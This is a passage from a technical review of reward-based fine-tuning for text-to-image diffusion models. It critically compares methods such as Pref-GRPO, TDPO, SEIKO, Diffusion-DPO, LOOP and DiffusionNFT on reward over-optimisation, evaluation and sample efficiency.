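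Using win rates as rewards assumes that a judge can compare two similar pictures more reliably than it can score each one. Win rates alone do not stop GRPO from amplifying small differences. If the judge's comparisons of four pictures give a consistent ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the pictures are. Evenly spaced ordinary scores give the same advantages. Any benefit must come from a more accurate judge, or from random answers that cancel out when the pictures are equally good.

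Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 on 5,000 prompts and tested it on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check specific details of each picture. The original model scored 61.3, compared with 58.8 after training on HPSv2, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward's individual scores, and 69.5 after training with Pref-GRPO. Pref-GRPO's example pictures also lacked the over-saturation of the HPSv2 run and the unnaturally dark style of the UnifiedReward run. But Pref-GRPO used a different judge as well as a different form of reward, so the comparison does not show how much the win rates contributed.

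Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, accept the diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion about large differences. Pairwise ranking ignores the size of a difference, while their method gives it extra weight:

$$A_i=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma},\qquad \Delta r_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

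With $\gamma=1$, a picture ten times further above the group's mean than another gets a hundred times the advantage. The method keeps the overall scale stable by normalising over the whole batch instead of each group. It assumes that small differences in reward are mostly noise and large ones mostly real. That assumption is sensible if the reward model's errors are small and random, but an odd texture that the reward model overrates by two points would dominate training even more than it would without this method.

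Sun and colleagues used DanceGRPO as their baseline, with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards. On FLUX.1, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while their method raised it to 0.67. DanceGRPO's developers had reported a rise with the same rewards but private prompts, so the choice of prompts may matter as much as the advantage formula. On long prompts in a later version of UniGenBench, Sun and colleagues' method scored 68.3, above DanceGRPO's 65.7 but below the original model's 69.2.

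He and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by training without dividing by the standard deviation. On the GenEval task without a KL penalty, the HPSv3 score ended at 6.91 instead of 6.73, recovering only 6% of the drop from 9.70. On text rendering, the change recovered 13% of the drop. The division therefore explains little of the damage in these runs. It could matter more for learned rewards, whose small differences are noisier than those of a rule that counts objects or letters.

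### Early stopping and a critic for each step

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the pictures get worse, the approach used with DDPO and AlignProp. This relies on somebody noticing the decline in time and on one stopping point suiting all prompts. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that having people inspect pictures during training does not scale well.

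They suspect that over-optimisation arises partly because methods like DDPO use only the finished picture's reward and ignore the order of the denoising steps. Their method, TDPO, trains a critic, a small network on top of the reward model's image encoder, to predict the final reward from each noisy image. Each step is then weighted by

$$r(x_T,c)-V_\phi(x_k,c) ,$$

where $V_\phi$ is the critic's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this difference a temporal reward, but it is the same kind of subtraction that DPOK makes with its value function. The prediction depends on the noisy image before the step and not on the step itself, so subtracting it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Training still aims for the highest reward. If the critic reduces over-optimisation, it does so by changing how the model gets there.

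TDPO updates the image model after every denoising step, or 100 times per round, while the standard DDPO run made two updates per round. Increasing DDPO's updates to 100 made it learn faster but over-optimise more. TDPO learned faster than either DDPO run and had better held-out scores at the same training reward, so frequent updates alone do not explain its results.

Zhang and colleagues also found that periodically resetting the critic's active neurons, those that respond to its inputs, reduced over-optimisation further, while resetting the dormant ones made it worse. They suggest that active neurons overfit to the pictures seen early in training and that dormant ones limit over-optimisation. In their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, resets worked better than a KL penalty.

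These tests used automatic scores and selected example pictures. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, shows examples in which TDPO itself has lost variety and content at a similar reward. Each paper's selected examples favour its own method, so the pictures are not enough to determine whether TDPO avoids these losses.

### Several rewards at once

Adding up rewards assumes that their errors differ and that somebody can find suitable weights. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, point to another difficulty: the highest reward that a good picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt. They argue that training every prompt towards one global target $C$, with the loss

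$$L=C-\sum_j w_jR_j(x) ,$$

pushes some prompts into over-optimisation. In this formula $C$ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient, so its value cannot be the cause. But the loss does keep rewarding higher scores for a prompt whose pictures are already as good as they can get.

Their method first generates 50 pictures per prompt and finds the Pareto frontier. A picture is on the frontier if no other picture scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Each prompt therefore has its own target. The method then pairs the scores of weaker pictures with scores on the frontier using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total difference between paired points is as small as possible. Training uses the rewards' gradients to close the gaps between the paired scores.

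Meanwhile, GPT-4o checks the pictures at regular intervals. When it detects early signs of collapse, the program removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. This amounts to automated early stopping for each reward. The program then uses the latest pictures to set new targets for the remaining rewards. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

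The method requires differentiable rewards. It also assumes that a reward is safe to optimise if it predicts people's choices accurately, but an accurate reward may still make rare errors, which training can magnify. Ba and colleagues call CLIP and HPS weak because they predicted 60% and 73% of choices correctly, and call ICT and HP strong because they reached about 88%.

Ba and colleagues also introduce the joint domination rate, which is the share of pictures that score higher than the original model's on every reward. Their joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every reward. These rates show failures that an average can hide. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 17.1% of the new method's pictures improved on all four rewards and 2.4% got worse on all four. The best baseline results were 13.7% and 2.6%.

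Ten annotators also compared pictures, preferring the new method to the original model in 76% of comparisons, to training on HP alone in 61%, and to a weighted sum of all four rewards in 80%. The study used 300 prompts, but every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests that each is based on 93 judgements. If so, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the advantage over HP alone is uncertain and the other two are clear.

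### How to measure over-optimisation

Most of these studies rely on held-out rewards. Zhang and colleagues plot the held-out reward against the training reward. This is more informative than a single final score, because a flattening or falling curve indicates over-optimisation and methods can be compared at the same training reward. Passaro and colleagues also compare models at equal reward. For each prompt, they measure variety and drift from the original model over 64 images, excluding any measure whose image encoder is related to one used in training.

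That exclusion matters because a held-out reward can share the training reward's mistakes. Suppose the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{train}}=q+s+e_1,\qquad r_{\text{held-out}}=q+s+e_2 ,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ an error that they share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent errors. Training can raise its reward through any of the first three terms. If it exploits $e_1$, the held-out reward does not rise. If it exploits $s$, the held-out reward rises too. When quality falls by 0.2 and the shared error grows by 0.5, the held-out reward still improves by 0.3.

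Shared errors are likely, since many reward models have similar training data and several start from CLIP. Wang and colleagues' FLUX.1 runs contain a clear example. The HPSv2 run produced over-saturated pictures and the UnifiedReward run dark ones, but both beat the original model on all three held-out scores:

| Training reward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
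| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

A different kind of check can help detect over-optimisation. UniGenBench registered the decline under HPSv2 but missed the dark style under UnifiedReward, presumably because it checks whether a picture shows the right things, not how it looks.

A loss of variety can accompany better scores. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists an aesthetic score of 6.15 for Flow-GRPO's collapsed PickScore run, compared with 5.92 for the run with a KL penalty. Diversity scores detect this kind of failure but do not measure image quality.

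Human ratings avoid these shared errors, but the studies that collect them are usually small. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) had eight people compare three methods on 30 prompts without knowing which was which. They chose the paper's method 51.4% of the time, against 29.4% and 19.2% for the other two. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one of the paper's authors was the only annotator and judged each of 30 prompts once. Even with an impartial judge, 30 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

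### Quality against distance from the original model

The most informative plot would show human-judged quality against the KL divergence from the pretrained model, for training runs of different lengths or penalty strengths. Readers could then see how far a model can move before further gains in reward make its images worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton drew curves of this kind for language models in a 2023 study, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They found that quality first rose with distance from the pretrained model and then fell.

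None of the image studies discussed here plots human ratings against distance in this way. *DeRaDiff* (2026) comes fairly close by training the image model SDXL at several penalty strengths and describing three of the results as mildly, moderately and severely over-optimised. But it measures damage as the Fréchet inception distance from a strongly penalised version of the model, so it counts any large change as damage, even one that people might like. Zhang and colleagues plot another learned reward against the training reward. The DNA test of ELEGANT had a known true reward, but it compared a few methods rather than tracing one over increasing distance.

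The missing experiment would need only 3,000 human judgements, 300 comparing each of ten versions of a model with the original. Each point on the curve would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

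## How many images and human judgements training takes

Papers on preference training often report better sample efficiency, but they count different things as samples. The four quantities that matter in practice are human judgements, reward queries (each scores one picture), denoising steps and computing time.

A method can lower one of these counts and raise another. A policy-gradient method that uses 48 prompts per round, 24 pictures per prompt and ten steps per picture, without guidance, needs 48 × 24 = 1,152 pictures per round, the same number of reward queries, and 11,520 runs of the network. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) also scores the unfinished picture at every step, after completing it in five quick steps. Each picture then takes 60 network runs instead of ten, and about ten reward queries instead of one, but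 training needs only a third to a half as many rounds. The table assumes 1,000 rounds for the ordinary method and 400 for the stepwise one.

| Cost | Scoring only finished pictures | Scoring every step |
|---|---|---|
| New human judgements | 0 | 0 |
| Pictures in training | 1,152,000 | 460,800 |
| Reward queries | 1.2 million | 4.6 million |
| Network runs to make and complete pictures | 11.5 million | 27.6 million |

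Scoring every step needs 60% fewer pictures but four times as many reward queries and 2.4 times as many network runs. Savani and colleagues still report that training converged 20 to 40% faster in total time, because the computer can complete the unfinished pictures in parallel. Scoring every step would be a poor choice if people had to answer the queries.

### Asking people during training

A reward model like ImageReward is trained on all its human judgements before the image model starts to change, so the image model can end up producing kinds of pictures that nobody has rated. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead collect judgements throughout training. Their method, SEIKO, repeats three steps.

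1. The current image model generates new pictures, and people (or a stand-in for them) rate them.
2. The computer trains a reward model $\hat r_i$ on all ratings so far, along with an estimate $\hat g_i$ of how wrong it may be about each picture.
3. Without asking for more ratings, the computer fine-tunes the image model to maximise
$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r_i(x)+\hat g_i(x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})-\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i-1}) ,$$
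where $p_{i-1}$ is the image model from the previous round.

The term $\hat g_i$ is an uncertainty bonus that rewards the image model for making pictures unlike those already rated. Without it, a model that early on finds glossy pictures that people like fairly well may never learn that they like watercolours more. If a new kind of picture is bad, the next ratings will show that and the bonus will shrink.

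One version of SEIKO describes each picture by a list of features $\phi(x)$ and sets

$$\hat g(x)=C\sqrt{\phi(x)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ adds up $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the rated pictures and $C$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose that pictures come in types with no features in common, that each feature list has length 1, and that $\lambda=1$. After $n$ ratings of a type, its bonus is $C/\sqrt{n+1}$, so it halves after three ratings and falls to a tenth after 99. A second version trains several reward models on random resamples of the ratings and uses the highest prediction.

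The bonus alone would favour meaningless noise, which nobody has rated either. The KL penalties are there to keep the search among plausible pictures. If $\beta_i=(i-1)\alpha$, as in the proof of SEIKO's guarantee, the optimum after round $i$ simplifies to

$$p_i(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[\hat r_j(x)+\hat g_j(x)\big]\Big).$$

This is the tilted distribution for the average of all the rewards used so far, including their bonuses. The tilt does not build up over the rounds, whereas it would with GARDO's moving reference model. But a diffusion model's Gaussian noise gives almost any array of pixels a small probability, so a very small $\alpha$ confines the search only weakly.

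SEIKO also comes with a guarantee. Let $J$ be the usual objective with the true reward, and suppose each round collects one rating. With high probability, for any competing distribution $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}J(p_i)\le\frac2K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb E_{x\sim p_i}\big[\hat g_i(x)\big].$$

The model's average shortfall is at most twice the average remaining uncertainty. If the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, this bound scales as $d/\sqrt K$ after $K$ ratings, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many ratings. With 100 features, and ignoring constants as well, a bound of 0.1 on a reward between 0 and 1 would take a million ratings. The proof also assumes that each round of fine-tuning reaches its exact optimum.

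In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 in four rounds with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 ratings, or 15,360 in total. The ratings came from the LAION aesthetic predictor instead of people.

| Method | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | 5.78 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 6.13 |
| SEIKO without the bonus or the penalty on each round's change | 6.24 |
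| Reward model trained once, on the original model's pictures | 7.22 |
| SEIKO with resampled reward models | 7.77 |
| SEIKO with the feature-based bonus | 8.17 |

Collecting ratings in rounds without the bonus or the penalty on each round's change did worse than training the reward model once. Because the experiment removed both together, it does not show which of them mattered. It also had no held-out reward, so the score of 8.17 may partly reflect over-optimisation. On fluorescent proteins, with 2,000 measurements, the two full versions scored 3.84 and 3.87, while the other methods scored between 3.62 and 3.66.

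People could supply this many ratings. At ten seconds each, 15,360 ratings take about 43 hours, and training has to wait for them only four times. But people disagree and get tired, and the experiment did not test how this affects SEIKO.

*HERO* (2024) uses human feedback during training. It learns a representation of the pictures from people's simple judgements and turns those judgements into a continuous reward for DDPO. It also starts generation from noise that led to pictures people liked, which speeds up training. It needed a quarter as much feedback as its baseline.

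### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, both from 2023, train the image model directly on people's choices. They adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models that starts from the formula for the tilted distribution. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,c)=\alpha\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c)}+\alpha\log Z(c) .$$

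The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown constant $Z(c)$ cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the model under training, $p_\theta$, gives the DPO loss

$$L=-\mathbb E\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_w\mid c)}-\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_l\mid c)}\right).$$

A language model can compute these probabilities, but a diffusion model can't. Bram Wallace and colleagues, who developed Diffusion-DPO, therefore replace the probability of a picture with the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The data contain only finished pictures, so they add noise to each picture, as in pretraining, to get approximate intermediate stages. They then move the average over stages outside the logarithm, which gives an upper bound on the loss and lets each update use one random time $t$. For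 Gaussian steps, the log ratio becomes a difference between squared errors in predicting the noise,

$$\Delta=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 ,$$

and the loss becomes

$$L=-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(-\alpha\,\omega(t)\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big),$$

where $\omega(t)$ is a weight that includes the number of steps. Training lowers the error on the preferred picture relative to the error on the other.

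Suppose $\alpha\omega=20$ and both errors start at 0.50, so the loss is 0.69. If the error on the preferred picture falls to 0.48 and the error on the other rises to 0.53, the loss drops to 0.31. The loss also drops to 0.31 if the errors rise to 0.52 and 0.57, although the model has become worse at denoising both pictures. This problem led Krea to change its version of DPO.

Training with Diffusion-DPO needs no reward queries and generates no pictures. Each comparison takes four network runs, two with the model being trained and two with the reference model, plus the update. The main requirement is a set of human comparisons collected beforehand. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* that such methods depend on what the collected pictures cover, while online methods can explore further.

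D3PO, by Kai Yang and colleagues, keeps DDPO's sequence of decisions. It compares two generated pictures and treats every step towards the preferred one as better than the matching step towards the other. With $\ell_k$ for $\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)}$, the loss for each step is

$$L_k=-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\ell_k^{\,w}-\alpha\,\ell_k^{\,l}\big).$$

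People can compare pictures that the model has just made, so their feedback can reflect the current model. But each new batch requires more human judgements, and the computer has to store the whole sequence of steps that produced each picture.

### Several pictures per prompt

When a reward model answers the queries, human time is no longer the bottleneck, and much of the cost comes from noisy gradients. Gupta and colleagues address this with leave-one-out PPO, or LOOP. It generates $K$ pictures per prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

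$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_i-\bar r) ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of all $K$ rewards. The second form shows that leaving out a picture's own reward only rescales the ordinary comparison with the group's mean. The main difference from GRPO is that LOOP does not divide by the standard deviation.

After training on the same prompts, Stable Diffusion 2 had an average aesthetic score on test prompts of 6.68 with DDPO. With LOOP, the average was 6.73 using two pictures per prompt, 7.12 using three and 7.71 using four. On four animal prompts, LOOP with four pictures per prompt also produced more varied results than DDPO.

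LOOP is more efficient than DDPO here only per prompt. With four pictures per prompt, it generates and scores four times as many pictures as DDPO. With two, it performs about as well as DDPO but uses twice as many pictures. Prompts are easy to get, so needing fewer of them is the least important gain in efficiency. A fairer test of the four-picture version would give DDPO four times as many prompts. A smaller experiment does suggest that the leave-one-out average works better than DDPO's running mean, which mixes in rewards from older versions of the model.

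The paper's proof also overstates the benefit by dividing the variance by $K^2$ when averaging $K$ independent estimates. The correct divisor is $K$, so four pictures cut the variance to a quarter, not a sixteenth.

The choice of prompts also matters. Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaGRPO* that training on the easiest prompts made the model much worse and that the hardest prompts were barely better than random ones, while prompts of medium difficulty clearly helped. Their method makes one noise-free picture for each candidate prompt and picks the prompt whose reward is closest to a running average. With eight candidates and groups of 24 pictures, this adds a third to the number of pictures and reward queries. The method also assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee.

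### Credit for individual steps

Because DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every step of a picture the same advantage, a step that puts an object in the wrong place gets credit if later steps repair the mistake. Savani and colleagues instead reward each step for its own improvement,

$$g_k=r_{k+1}-r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward of the picture completed from stage $k$ without noise. The gains add up to the final reward minus the reward predicted from the starting noise. All pictures in a group share that noise, so the subtraction does not affect their ranking.

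If $r_k$ were the exact value function, $g_k$ would be the step's true advantage, which is the expected final reward after the step minus the expected final reward before it. But completing the picture without noise gives one possible result rather than the average over all of them, so the estimate can be biased. Savani and colleagues also tried crediting steps for later gains. This didn't help significantly, as one would expect if $r_k$ already approximates the value function well.

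Their method reached a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO in three of four settings, but the extra scoring can take a lot of time and hardware. With UnifiedReward as the judge, scoring took 115 seconds per round instead of 49, on eight additional GPUs. The paper says that generation takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as with Flow-GRPO, but its timings for ImageReward, 29.8 and 7.9 seconds, differ by a factor of 3.8.

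*Explore or Converge?* uses different rewards at different stages. Early steps are rewarded for moving away from the starting noise, and only the middle steps receive the preference reward. The paper reports 36.7% faster convergence, but the extra rewards also change the training objective.

### Training on newly noised pictures: DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use step probabilities. The current model can generate pictures with any sampler. The method keeps only the finished pictures and their rewards, adds fresh noise to the pictures, and trains the model on them with a version of the ordinary flow-model loss.

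The method first converts each reward to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the average of the prompt's group. Let $v=z-\epsilon$ be the usual training target and $v_{\text{old}}$ the velocity predicted by the model that made the pictures. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb E\Big[r\,\lVert v_\theta^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^--v\rVert^2\Big],$$

$$v_\theta^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta ,\qquad v_\theta^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta .$$

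With $\beta=1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the new velocity and $v_\theta^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old velocity. Training moves the new velocity towards the velocities of good pictures and the mirror image towards those of bad pictures, which pushes the new velocity away from the bad ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed this push, rewards collapsed almost at once.

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the optimum

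$$v_\theta(x_t,t)=v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)+\frac2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,v\mid x_t) .$$

When the change is small, this matches the tilted distribution with $\alpha=\beta/2$. But each later round starts from a newer model, and the loss does not penalize distance from the pretrained model, so the tilt can keep growing.

Small values of $\beta$ also make the target unrealistic. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a good picture with velocity 1 and $r=1$ or a bad one with velocity −1 and $r=0$. The optimal velocity is 1 for $\beta=1$ but 10 for $\beta=0.1$, a value that Zheng and colleagues also use. Training presumably works at that setting because new pictures are collected long before the model reaches the target.

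On GenEval, DiffusionNFT raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in computing time. The starting score of 0.24 is low because DiffusionNFT trains without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the original model scores 0.63.

Training without guidance also halves the network runs per denoising step, so part of the speed-up may not come from the new loss. Savani and colleagues' experiments show that Flow-GRPO can also run without guidance, but the main comparison did not include that version. Faster training can also lead to faster over-optimisation, as the GARDO experiments showed for DiffusionNFT without a penalty.

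Zheng and colleagues' own results with several rewards look better. After 1,700 iterations, a single model scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. Its aesthetic score, which was not used in training, was 6.01, compared with 5.36 for the original model with guidance. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the approach to models that predict the average velocity over an interval.

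### A guarantee for continuous time

The theory of sample efficiency is much weaker than these experiments might suggest. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for a controlled SDE whose drift and reward are unknown. Its algorithm, PURE, keeps every drift and reward function that fits the measurements so far. It then follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these functions and takes a measurement at a random time.

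After $N$ measurements, the gap to the best policy is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\Big(T\sqrt{D_r}+L\,T^{3/2}e^{\Lambda T/2}\sqrt{D_f}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}} .$$

Here $D_r$ and $D_f$ measure the complexity of the possible rewards and drifts, and $L$ depends on how sharply the reward and the policy can vary. Halving the gap takes roughly four times as many measurements. The proof assumes that the drift, reward, noise level and policy change smoothly, that the true drift and reward are among the functions considered, and that the computer can find the best policy exactly.

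The factor $e^{\Lambda T/2}$ can make the bound useless. If the drift can change ten times as fast as its input, and the policy and noise level are constant, then $\Lambda=201$. For $T=1$, this multiplies the number of measurements by $e^{201}$, about $10^{87}$. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier continuous-time results also grow exponentially with $T$ and warn against comparing them directly with discrete-time bounds.

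In preference training the drift is known, so the exponential term disappears. The theorem still does not fit this setting well, because it assumes a reward that builds up along the path, while an image reward model scores the finished image. So the theorem does not show that continuous time reduces the number of images needed.

In their diffusion experiment, Zhao and colleagues modified SEIKO to take four measurements from each generated path and compared it with the original, using 19,200 measurements for each version. The modified version achieved similar aesthetic scores in about half the training time.

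With the reported sampling weights, about 83% of measurements are taken at the end of the path. Four independent draws therefore often measure the same finished image more than once, and the repeats add no information when a fixed network provides the score. The experiment shows that SEIKO can run with fewer generated paths, but both versions use continuous time, so it does not test discrete-time methods.

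### Reported costs

The last column of the table lists any fair comparisons. Other figures cannot be ranked against one another because the tasks, models and units differ. Even SEIKO and ELEGANT, which both trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the aesthetic predictor, are not directly comparable, because ELEGANT also uses the predictor's gradient.

| Method | Reported cost | Reported result | Needs the reward's gradient? | Can be compared with |
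|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 15,360 ratings from a predictor | Aesthetic score 8.17 | Only its own learned reward's | Its baselines with the same number of ratings |
| SEIKO with PURE's sampling | 19,200 measurements, half of SEIKO's time | Similar aesthetic score | Only its own learned reward's | SEIKO in the same test |
| HERO | A quarter of its baseline's human feedback | Better alignment with that feedback | No | Its baseline |
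| Diffusion-DPO | Human comparisons collected beforehand, no reward queries | – | No reward model | No online method, by reward queries |
| LOOP, four pictures per prompt | DDPO's prompts, four times its pictures | Aesthetic score 7.71, against 6.68 for DDPO | No | DDPO per prompt, not per picture |
| Stepwise credit | Two to three times fewer rounds, 20–40% less time | Higher final reward in three of four settings | No | Flow-GRPO by time, not by reward queries |
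| Flow-GRPO | Over 5,000 iterations with guidance | GenEval 0.95 | No | DiffusionNFT, allowing for guidance |
| DiffusionNFT | About 1,000 iterations without guidance | GenEval 0.98 | No | Flow-GRPO, allowing for guidance |
| ELEGANT | Up to 12,800 reward queries | Aesthetic score 8.62 | Yes | Its baselines by queries, not by computation |
| Adjoint Matching | 40,000 scored pictures | HPSv2 up from 17.89 to 24.49 | Yes | ReFL and DRaFT at similar computing time |
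| Score as Action | 20 epochs, no computing time given | Faster rise in ImageReward than discrete-time training | No | No other method by computing time |
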